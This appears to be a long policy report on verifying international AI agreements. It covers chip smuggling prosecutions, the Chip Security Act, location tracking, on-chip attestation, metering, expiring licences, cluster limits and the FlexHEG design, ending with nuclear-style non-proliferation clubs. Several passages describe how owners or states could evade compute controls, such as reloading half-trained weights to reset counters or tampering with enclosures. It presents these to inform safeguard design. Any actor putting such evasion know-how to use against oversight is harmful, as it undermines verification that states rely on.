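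Trade records provide firmer evidence, but of a much smaller trade. C4ADS, an American non-profit, found that $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips moved through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. It also found that Chinese research institutions bought 56 chips for $1.7 million over about seven months. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so its totals are minimums.

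A model's weights may also contain evidence of which chips it was trained on. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of models from four Chinese companies and concluded that the companies had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. But as Fernholz points out, the companies could have rented those chips in another country, so DePue's finding can't show how many were smuggled.

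All this makes a cap on training harder to verify. Epoch AI's range spans about 1.3 million chips, nine times the number of H100s in the 100-day example.

### What prosecutors have found

In the Super Micro case, the indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that $510 million of equipment then went to China. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the price in C4ADS's records, $510 million would buy at most about 17,000 chips. Although the case is large, that would be only about an eighth of the think-tank estimate for 2024.

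Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia chips. They say that 74 reached China and that the coast guard seized the other 56 in May 2026. The suspects allegedly used shell companies and forged documents, and declared Japan as the destination. One of the suspects is an Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors call the "core figure" in the network. Nvidia told Taiwanese officials that it disagreed with the charges, and has said its investigation found no sign that the manager knew about the alleged smuggling, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*.

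Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that American authorities have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration. They are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres with Nvidia chips. BIS agents inspected the company in June 2025, but the authorities had announced no charges against it by late 2026, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in the Super Micro and Megaspeed investigations.

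### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would have to set the requirement, and chipmakers would have to report credible information that their products had been diverted. The department would also study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

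The bill doesn't prescribe a technology. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and timed signals as possible methods. Smugglers already forge paperwork, so another statement from the owner would add little, whereas a timed signal would be evidence from the chip itself.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. A House committee had passed it unanimously in March, and the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have done every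 year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected President Trump to sign the defence bill because Trump wants the military spending.

Nvidia's position has changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could implement the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

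Nvidia had already built something similar. Its Fleet Intelligence software runs on a customer's servers and sends operating data to an Nvidia service, which can use communication delays to help estimate where the chips are. On 30 November, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

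The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during audits. Coverage also doesn't measure success against smuggling, because the customers most willing to install the software are probably the least likely to smuggle.

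### Privacy, security and cost

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale and that owners could fool it by sending signals through other computers. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software weaken the first claim. The second is sound for systems that rely on internet addresses, but if a system times signals, a detour makes the chip look farther away, not nearer.

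Hoefer's security objection is harder to dismiss. Making chips remotely contactable could give hackers a new way to attack them, and a database of chip locations would interest foreign intelligence services. Supporters reply that the chip only needs to be able to answer the server, and doesn't need a GPS receiver or remote off switch. That would limit the danger, but the database would still need protection.

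On privacy, the Atlantic Council article argues that timing can confirm a chip's location without monitoring what its user does. This is true of a timing check alone, but Fleet Intelligence also collects operating data from servers. A foreign company might reasonably object to sending that data to an American supplier, even if it would accept a timing check.

Hoefer also expects honest companies to bear most of the cost while smugglers find ways around the system. The published cost estimates for timing servers are small compared with chipmakers' profits, and making smuggling slower and more expensive would be useful even if some continued. But those estimates leave out the staff needed to follow up suspicious results. The Atlantic Council article, which supports the bill, acknowledges that BIS would need more staff. In 2025, BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

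## Can hardware show or limit what a chip is used for?

A register and a timing check can show that 100,000 AI chips are in a known data centre, but the owner could still be using them for a forbidden training run. To check a rule about use, inspectors need evidence of what the chips compute. Engineers have proposed four main mechanisms that would supply this evidence or limit what the chips can do:

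| Mechanism | What it shows or blocks | Whom others must trust | Rule it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload attestation | Shows which program and data a chip loaded | The manufacturer who installs the chip's secret key, and whoever audits the program | A ban on certain data or training methods, or a compulsory safety test |
| Compute metering | Shows how many operations a chip performed | The meter's designer, and whoever guards the chip against tampering | A cap on the size of training runs |
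| Expiring licences | Stops or slows a chip whose licence has run out | Whoever issues the licences | Approval before large training runs, or export controls |
| Cluster limits | Blocks fast links to chips outside an approved group | Whoever sets the limit, and whoever guards the chips | A ban on large clusters without approval |

### Attestation and metering

Attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. When a program starts, a protected part of the chip computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip signs the hash with its secret key, and an inspector checks the signature with a matching public key. Nvidia's H100 already has such a protected part, called a trusted execution environment, because cloud customers want assurance that nobody else can read their data.

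A signed hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is harmless, so someone still has to examine the program. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also point out that attestation records what ran on a chip but doesn't stop the owner from running something else. As of April 2025, Nvidia's attestation covered only a single server, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands of chips.

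A meter counts the chip's operations. The H100 has counters for operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against cheating. Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware (the software that runs its basic functions) can access them. An inspector would need a meter that signs its readings and that the owner can't alter.

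A count of operations also doesn't show what they were for. A chip that has done 10^22 operations may have spent nine months training a model or answering customers' questions. Researchers have built software that distinguishes AI training from other computing by its power use and network traffic. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95 per cent across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested such software against users who try to fool it. The software also wouldn't have helped the inspector in the earlier example, who had to tell a hacking model from a programming model, because both runs were AI training.

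### Licences and cluster limits

A chip with an expiring licence works for a set time or a set amount of computation, and then needs a new signed licence. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence unless the owner showed that it had followed the rules. The owner can load the licence by hand, so the chip doesn't have to be connected to the internet.

A chip's owner controls what reaches it, and so could block a command to stop. Blocking a licence renewal would gain the owner nothing, because the chip stops working when the licence expires. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls expiring licences the only reliable form of remote off-switch.

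One design would spread about 10,000 tiny licensing circuits across the chip, each controlling some essential function, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that they would have to be larger to withstand a skilled attacker. A milder design, from the research organisation RAND, would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

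Cluster limits rely on the enormous amount of data that chips in a large training run exchange. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two versions. In a "fixed set", a group of chips can exchange data quickly only with one another. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them, and a regulator can change how many chips each one may connect to. A fixed set is simpler, but chips in large clusters often fail, and engineers have not yet worked out how an owner could replace one without creating a way around the limit.

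One proposal would limit traffic outside a group of chips to 1 gigabyte a second, whereas an H100's fastest links carry 900. But developers are learning to train models with much less communication. The chips that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and the method may not work for frontier models. Still, a limit on link speed could become useless while a limit on operations still worked. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit on link speed would prevent frontier training without restricting other scientific computing.

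A cheat may also need to tamper with only a few chips. If two groups each work on half of a training run, those chips could pass the results between them. Despite these problems, cluster limits are popular with treaty designers. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five restrict communication between chips, four include kill switches (functions that disable a chip), and three include licences enforced by firmware.

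### How would flexHEG work?

The proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would combine all these functions in one device. Because AI and the rules for it may change faster than states can replace their chips, the device would include a small programmable computer, the "guarantee processor", which could check compliance with whatever rules the states agree on. A secure enclosure would protect both this processor and the AI chip.

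Petrie and Aarne favour placing the guarantee processor on the path by which data enters and leaves the AI chip. There it can monitor the traffic and encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. This placement also has a political advantage, because states can check the AI chip's work without knowing its internal design, which the manufacturer keeps secret.

The guarantee processor can be much less powerful than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which is enough to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 main units. By repeating a random sample of calculations, the processor could catch a chip that misreported its work. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power.

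The enclosure could have a fine conductive mesh in its walls, whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. A tamper-evident enclosure only needs to show an inspector that someone has broken in. A tamper-responsive one erases the chip's secret keys at once, and may also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Evidence of tampering is enough if states only want to know what a chip has done and inspectors check the enclosure. A guarantee about what the chip will do requires it to stop working before the owner can remove the rule.

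Cooling and repairs make the enclosure difficult to design. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving an intruder a way in. Technicians also need to replace broken parts, but an enclosure they can open is easier to attack. An enclosure around a whole rack of chips would be quicker to develop than one around each chip, but technicians would probably need to open it more often.

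The guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it. Suppose five governments each hold a signing key and a change needs four signatures. No single government could then impose a rule or veto one. The processor could also require different numbers of signatures for different changes, such as three to adjust a FLOP limit within an agreed range and all five to change who holds the keys. This could give a treaty body the flexible powers that Baker recommends, with the voting procedure built into the hardware.

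Owners might refuse to install a rule they disliked. To prevent this, a licence could specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. If licences lasted three months, an owner could put off a new rule for three months at most.

### Checking a FLOP limit without seeing the model

Suppose two states agree to limit training runs to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a guarantee processor and each delivering 4 × 10^14 operations a second. After 87 days the run has used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer wants to prove that it stayed below the limit, but doesn't want to reveal the weights, the model's design or the exact size of the run. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method that would work roughly like this:

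1. The operator turns the chips off and on again to clear their memory. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new identity number and sets its counter to zero.
2. During training, each guarantee processor counts the operations of its own chip.
3. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of every chip that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is already on the list, it keeps the higher count.
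4. The list attached to the finished weights has 100,000 entries, averaging 3 × 10^21 operations each. They add up to 3 × 10^26.
5. A guarantee processor compares the total with the limit and signs a statement that this model took less than 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The other state receives only the statement, and checks the signature.

The separate entries prevent double counting. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, the correct total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a list, A has an entry of 2,000 for itself and one of 1,000 for B. The list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, a small fraction of the data the chips already exchange.

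A developer could try to cheat by stopping a run partway, saving the half-trained weights, and loading them into a new run as if they were ordinary training data. This would reset the counters to zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could check samples of incoming data and approve its hash, or that the device could refuse large amounts of data until a set time had passed. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs with nine delays between them, which would take more than two years. The audit would be quicker for an honest developer, but the auditor would see some of the training data, which would slightly weaken the secrecy the method is supposed to protect.

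The signed statement covers only one model. At the same speed, the 100,000 chips could do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, so the declared run accounts for less than a quarter of their capacity, leaving enough for a second run above the limit. To rule that out, the developer would need further statements that account for the rest of the chips' capacity, including idle time. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting, and like sampling, it would miss undeclared chips.

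Developers can also improve a model after the count ends by training it further on other chips or combining it with other models. Petrie and colleagues think a cheat is unlikely to gain more from this than from a tenfold increase in compute, and they recommend setting limits low enough to allow for it. But they give no experimental evidence for the figure, and a tenfold margin is a lot to ask of states that already disagree about where to set the limit.

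### Reporting or automatic enforcement?

The guarantee processor could block any operation that would exceed the limit, instead of reporting that a run stayed within it. According to Petrie and colleagues, blocking would work even against people who don't fear punishment, such as terrorists. It would also make sudden withdrawal from an agreement harder for a powerful state. A state that makes its own chips could still leave gradually, by producing new ones without the device.

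With automatic enforcement, a mistake in the rule could stop honest users from working, and whoever controls the rules gains an easy way to exert power over everyone's computing. With reporting, states still have to decide how to respond to a violation, which is slower but allows for explanations and negotiation.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise called a binding commitment. An owner locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period, and the device proves to others that the owner can't undo the lock. Two rivals could take turns committing a small part of their stock at a time, so that neither had to risk its whole stock by going first.

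One of the designers, David Dalrymple, originally imagined a device that would enforce the agreed rules entirely by itself, so that no authority would need to know where a chip was or who owned it. He and his co-authors now think that at least early versions couldn't do this. A chip can't detect its user's intentions, such as whether someone looking for software flaws means to repair them. States would also be unwise to trust an untested device completely. They would still need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of chips and owners, though FlexHEG would reduce how much inspectors have to see.

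### How ready is the technology?

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to track an invention from a basic idea (level 1) to a proven system (level 9). "Currently deployable" means levels 7 to 9, where working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" (4 to 6) means that the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" (2 to 3) means that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" (1) means that nobody has a clear way to build it. The ratings most relevant here are:

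| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Attestation that builds on existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Limits on cluster size through equipment outside the chip | Near-term |
| Attestation of AI workloads, secure enough for regulators | Requires R&D |
| Compute meters on the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Licences and off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
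| Cluster limits built into the chip | Speculative |
| Training runs that start only after several parties sign | Speculative |

These are one author's judgements from published work, without a formal survey of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The main conclusion is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. That seems right for anything on the chip, but not for physical inspection, which Ansari rates as ready and places at the core of a treaty system.

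In the other taxonomy from 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten consider whether each type of control would still work if dangerous training runs became smaller, but they don't rate readiness. They are optimistic about monitoring declared facilities, mainly because inspectors could have the power cut off if they can't establish what the chips are doing. If they are right, a treaty could work without on-chip mechanisms, but states would have to accept that their data centres might sometimes be shut down for lack of proof.

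For new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all the leading designs, and that those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment. The two estimates are similar but not independent, because Aarne worked on both.

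The millions of AI chips already in use would need something simpler. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising option is to replace or reprogram the network card, which connects the chips in a server to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier. If the new parts are easy to fit, deployment might take two to four years. A firmware update would avoid opening the servers, but the manufacturer would have to cooperate, because many devices accept only firmware it has signed. States could also use monitoring equipment that is separate from the chips.

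An agreement couldn't safely leave out older chips, even after they had fallen behind the frontier. If enough of the H100s in the earlier example still worked in 2032, they could complete the same 100-day run. If the limit is a fixed number of FLOP, old chips can be used to exceed it for as long as they last.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, excluding manufacturing and installation. That is tiny compared with what companies spend on data centres. They roughly estimate that owners would tolerate an extra 1 or 2 per cent on the cost of a data centre in normal circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with strong support from top leaders.

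They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished their biggest planned data centres. That now looks unrealistic. Engineers have built a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but in April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attacks.

### Could a state break the protections?

Security experts don't consider today's AI chips secure against a state that possesses them. The H100's security features are meant mainly to protect cloud customers from one another, and according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, they don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Special enclosures would help, but Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat even the best ones available. When they wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the main American standard for cryptographic equipment.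 Those devices protect small security processors, and engineers would have to adapt the technology to AI chips, which produce far more heat.

The mechanisms can still be useful, because a violator would need to defeat a great many chips. A specialised laboratory may be able to alter one chip, but the 100-day run needs 145,000. Ansari therefore argues that the protections don't have to be unbreakable. They need to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and ensure that cheating by states leaves traces inspectors can find, for instance through random checks like Shavit's.

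The argument is weaker where one successful attack affects many chips. A few compromised chips could link two clusters, and a thief who stole the key for signing licences could issue licences to anyone. A state might also plant a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, and every chip from that production run would have it. Ansari considers such a weakness a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips.

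States would therefore want more than a stronger enclosure. Before relying on the devices, they would want to have independent experts try to break them and to monitor the factories that make them. Each chip should have its own secret key, so that stealing one doesn't expose the rest. Seals, cameras and unannounced inspections would add protection. None of these measures is perfect, and some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. But Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of the chips in a data centre without leaving evidence.

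### Kill switches and back doors

Remote disabling is easiest to justify for smuggled chips. Under ordinary export controls, officials have to find a diverted chip and persuade another country to act. A chip that needs a new licence every few months would stop working even if officials did neither. The threat alone might deter buyers from paying a high price for hardware with a short life.

China has objected to the possibility of such controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions on exported chips. It also cited claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical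 evidence at the time.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post that also rejected kill switches. He argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit any such built-in control, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He compared these controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have had access to the keys, but the project collapsed after public opposition and the discovery of a design flaw.

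Reber's security argument is strong against a switch that one authority controls. If someone disrupted licence renewals, data centres that hospitals and banks rely on could stop working. The argument is much weaker against functions that only report what a chip has done, and Nvidia itself sells chips with attestation. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers. Its later decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers suggests it is more willing to monitor chips than to disable them.

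Nvidia's assurances can't settle China's objection, because no buyer can test a chip with 80 billion transistors thoroughly enough to prove it has no hidden function. An openly declared licence would raise a different problem, because if every advanced chip needed American approval to keep running, the United States could switch off much of another country's AI industry during an unrelated dispute. Ansari points out that the IAEA has no power to shut down a member's nuclear plants remotely, and considers remotely disabling chips politically speculative even if engineers can build the mechanism.

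Petrie and colleagues propose making the device fully open to deal with the suspicion. Its designers would publish the plans and software, and experts from rival states would question each decision. Inspectors would then pick finished devices at random, take them apart and compare them with the plans. Because this destroys the devices, inspectors could check only a sample and would also have to watch the factory. Petrie and Aarne add that each AI chip could have three guarantee processors, each from a different manufacturer, that would compare results and decide by majority. A state would then have less need to trust any one supplier.

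Other parts of the design would limit what anyone could do with an off-switch. Licences could require signatures from a majority of a group of governments. A chip without a licence could still do small or pre-approved tasks, so a hospital could keep using an approved model. These permissions would be permanent, so nobody could correct a mistake in them without the owner's cooperation. The sensors that destroy a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

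For governments that still don't want a switch, Petrie and colleagues suggest using the devices only for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and never forcing owners to install an update. A smuggler could keep using stolen chips, so this version would do little for export controls. But the United States and China could use it to check each other's training runs without gaining the power to stop them.

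## What would limiting advanced AI to a few states require?

Rival states need to inspect each other's data centres only if they have agreed to limit what each of them builds. A club of leading states could instead leave its members free to develop advanced AI and concentrate on keeping it from everyone else. The members would need far fewer of the inspections and devices described above, but they would have to control the spread of chips and model weights, keep their own rivalry from becoming dangerous, and give excluded states a reason to accept the arrangement.

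### The NPT+ model

Emery-Xu and colleagues base NPT+ on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. NPT+ combines a regime that keeps the technology among a few major powers, norms for how those powers use it, and economic help for the states left out. For AI, that help might include access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers and get answers without receiving the model's weights.

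The norms could be modest. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither country had to reveal anything about its AI systems to make that agreement.

The members could also monitor each other less closely than under a treaty that capped development. Tracking goods that cross a border reveals less about a country than inspecting what happens inside it. If an outsider obtained the technology, there would be few possible suppliers to investigate. Members could tolerate more mistakes, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that members might only need to show one another information such as their military doctrines, which they could reveal without compromising their weapons.

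This argument works better for chips than for weights, which can be sent abroad over a network. The comparison with a tenth nuclear state also assumes that the newcomer is a government, but a terrorist group with a model that helped it make a pathogen could kill a great many people without affecting the balance of power.

The lighter monitoring would mostly benefit members of the AI club. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections that the nuclear powers largely avoid, and the club would probably want to check how outsiders used any chips it sold them.

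### What would weaken the club?

Excluded states would lose money, because the restricted technology has civilian uses, and would press for looser rules. Companies inside the club that wanted to sell to them would press for the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as the danger seems to recede. Western states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a strict body called CoCom, then replaced it with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement after the Cold War. A club that prevented disasters might therefore find it harder to justify its rules.

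The sellers' argument goes beyond self-interest. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers with different access to American AI chips. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) warned that excessive control would cut American companies off from major markets and could slow AI development, but it still favoured keeping tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. Model developers face a similar pressure to sell widely, since they earn more when more people use their models, as AI Frontiers points out.

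The club's leading members might also neglect to enforce its rules. A major power has reasons to help a friendly state acquire the technology, or to ignore what it is doing. In the 1980s the United States continued to aid Pakistan, despite strong evidence of its nuclear weapons programme, because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Enforcement also takes a lot of effort and resources. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite historical research that found that non-proliferation ranked alongside the reconstruction of Europe among American priorities. An AI club would need a similar commitment, probably for decades.

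Monitoring remains a problem even if everyone wants to enforce the rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues say South Africa developed nuclear weapons entirely undetected, which is a slight overstatement. A Soviet satellite spotted a suspected test site in the Kalahari in 1977, but South Africa didn't admit to having built bombs until 1993. AI would probably be harder to monitor than nuclear technology, except perhaps for the chips.

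### When would a club be useful?

Whether NPT+ is a good idea depends on three things that Emery-Xu and colleagues say nobody can know yet. One is whether outsiders can enjoy the benefits of AI without receiving the technology itself or its dangerous inputs. The nuclear regime had a reasonable answer, because a country can run an ordinary power reactor on fuel that isn't enriched enough for a bomb. AI chips don't divide so neatly. Suppose the club gave a country 20,000 H100s to run medical and educational models. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, those chips could also do a training run of this size in 100 days:

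20,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the estimate for GPT-4. The club could keep the chips on its own territory and sell the AI's output, but the restriction would be very hard to maintain if a country's economy depended on having the chips within its borders.

It also matters whether AI favours destruction over defence. Emery-Xu and colleagues call a technology "destruction-dominant" if it can cause enormous damage and there is no defence against it. They describe an experiment in which researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours. Some were known nerve agents, and the software predicted that many others would be more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest. Making such a chemical and delivering it as a weapon is still hard, but if AI made those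 steps easy too, keeping AI in few hands would probably be essential.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence would leave the nuclear powers vulnerable to one another but could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. If he is right, a club of states with the technology would have a strong reason to keep it from small groups, while its members would have less to fear from each other. But AI can also help defenders, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do, so withholding such tools might make countries outside the club less safe.

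Restriction can also become less feasible as it becomes more necessary. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds nuclear-style governance suitable for AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical assets that others can monitor. He thinks genetic engineering is a better precedent for AI that is dangerous but easily accessible. If a dangerous model could run on a laptop, the club would therefore have very little it could control, even though its reason to act would be strongest.

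Incomplete restrictions could even do harm. A state with some computing power, but much less than its rivals, might skip safety work to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safer, and a state with serious enemies and few chips may be especially unwilling to give it up.

### What if the members keep taking risks?

It is still unclear whether club members will have less reason to take risks as AI matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this happened with the nuclear powers, because each extra warhead eventually added little. Something similar could happen with AI if developers learned to make a certain type of system reliably follow its creators' intentions. States with such systems might see little point in building riskier ones for a small gain in ability. NPT+ could then be enough for safety and stability.

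But if a riskier system always offers a worthwhile advantage, members will keep cutting corners to stay ahead of each other, and keeping other states out won't stop them. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each member has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, independently of the others. With *n* members over *t* years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99^(*n* × *t*)

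If the risk halves every year instead, the total soon levels off:

| | 3 members, 20 years | 3 members, 50 years | 10 members, 20 years | 10 members, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk stays at 1% a year | 45% | 78% | 87% | 99% |
| Risk starts at 1% and halves every year | 6% | 6% | 18% | 18% |

The 1 per cent is illustrative. A smaller club is safer in both rows, but if the annual risk never falls, having fewer members only delays the catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the size of the club doesn't affect how careful each member is, but it might. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, so a club of two or three near-equals could still be reckless. In the same model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

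The nuclear precedent is also less reassuring than Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest. The United States had more than 30,000 warheads in the late 1960s, long after it could retaliate against any attack, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. Diminishing returns helped make limits possible, but took decades to have much effect. The non-proliferation regime survived that period, though a nuclear war could easily have ended it.

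It is unclear whether AI will reach a similar plateau. AI Frontiers' critique of the nuclear analogy argues that the strategic value of AI is continuous, whereas a first nuclear weapon transforms a state's position at once. If every improvement in AI brings further advantage, a state may never feel that it has enough. But small advantages also give a state less reason to gamble on an unsafe system. The worst case for NPT+ is probably that each step brings a large gain and members believe that whoever takes it first can stop the others from catching up.

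### Two other non-proliferation plans

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, would make membership of the club depend on following common safety rules for frontier AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more concerned with terrorists and small pariah states, which they call "rogue actors". They expect great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them lasting dominance. The three plans differ on most of the practical questions:

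| | NPT+ | Chips for Peace | Superintelligence Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | A few major powers | The United States and its democratic allies at first, then most states that accept the rules | No fixed club; all states have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors |
| **Restricted inputs** | Mainly AI chips and the equipment for making them | Chips, chip-making equipment, large amounts of cloud computing, and the weights of risky models | High-end chips and the weights of the most advanced models |
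| **Weight security** | Users reach models through an API | Every holder of a frontier model meets security standards | States and companies guard against theft and leaks by insiders |
| **Benefits offered** | Economic aid and access to AI services | Subsidised access, help with local needs, computing capacity, training or cash | Mainly protection from terrorism |
| **Enforcement** | Rewards and threats from the major powers | Inspections, reviews by other members, and expulsion | Chip tracking and action against smuggling; sabotage between great powers |

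All three proposals draw on nuclear history, but only NPT+ necessarily keeps advanced AI within a few states. O'Keefe's club could grow to include most of the world, because any state that follows the rules can join. The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues would allow many governments to have advanced AI as long as terrorists couldn't get it.

### Deciding who belongs

Any club of states first needs to agree on its members, though it could start small. O'Keefe suggests his framework might at first look much like a new CoCom, with allies coordinating their export controls.

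China is the hardest case because a policy can't treat it as both a member and a target. Emery-Xu and colleagues want a club that leaves the United States and China free to build what they like, yet one of their examples of non-proliferation is the American attempt to keep advanced chips from China. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should join, but warns that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the framework if China weren't a member. The United States therefore has the most to offer China while China still needs foreign chips, but that is also when Washington is most tempted to exclude it.

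Countries just behind the leading states would be nearly as difficult to deal with. Limiting advanced AI to two states would make enemies of others, such as India, but allowing twenty to have it would require all twenty governments to guard their chips and laboratories well. An advantage of O'Keefe's approach is that excluded states would know what they had to do to join.

### Guarding chips and weights

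To control chips, members would need compatible export rules, since one lenient member could supply everyone else. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, so a fairly small group of states could begin. The rules would also have to cover cloud computing, or an excluded state could rent access to chips it wasn't allowed to buy. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose checking that owners have taken obsolete chips out of use.

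Weights would require at least as much protection, because a thief could use them immediately. Secrecy has a poor record even in wartime. Hatz reports a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to prepare for disloyal employees and ideologically motivated leaks as well as hackers. They also recognise that strict security slows research, which adds to the temptation to cut corners.

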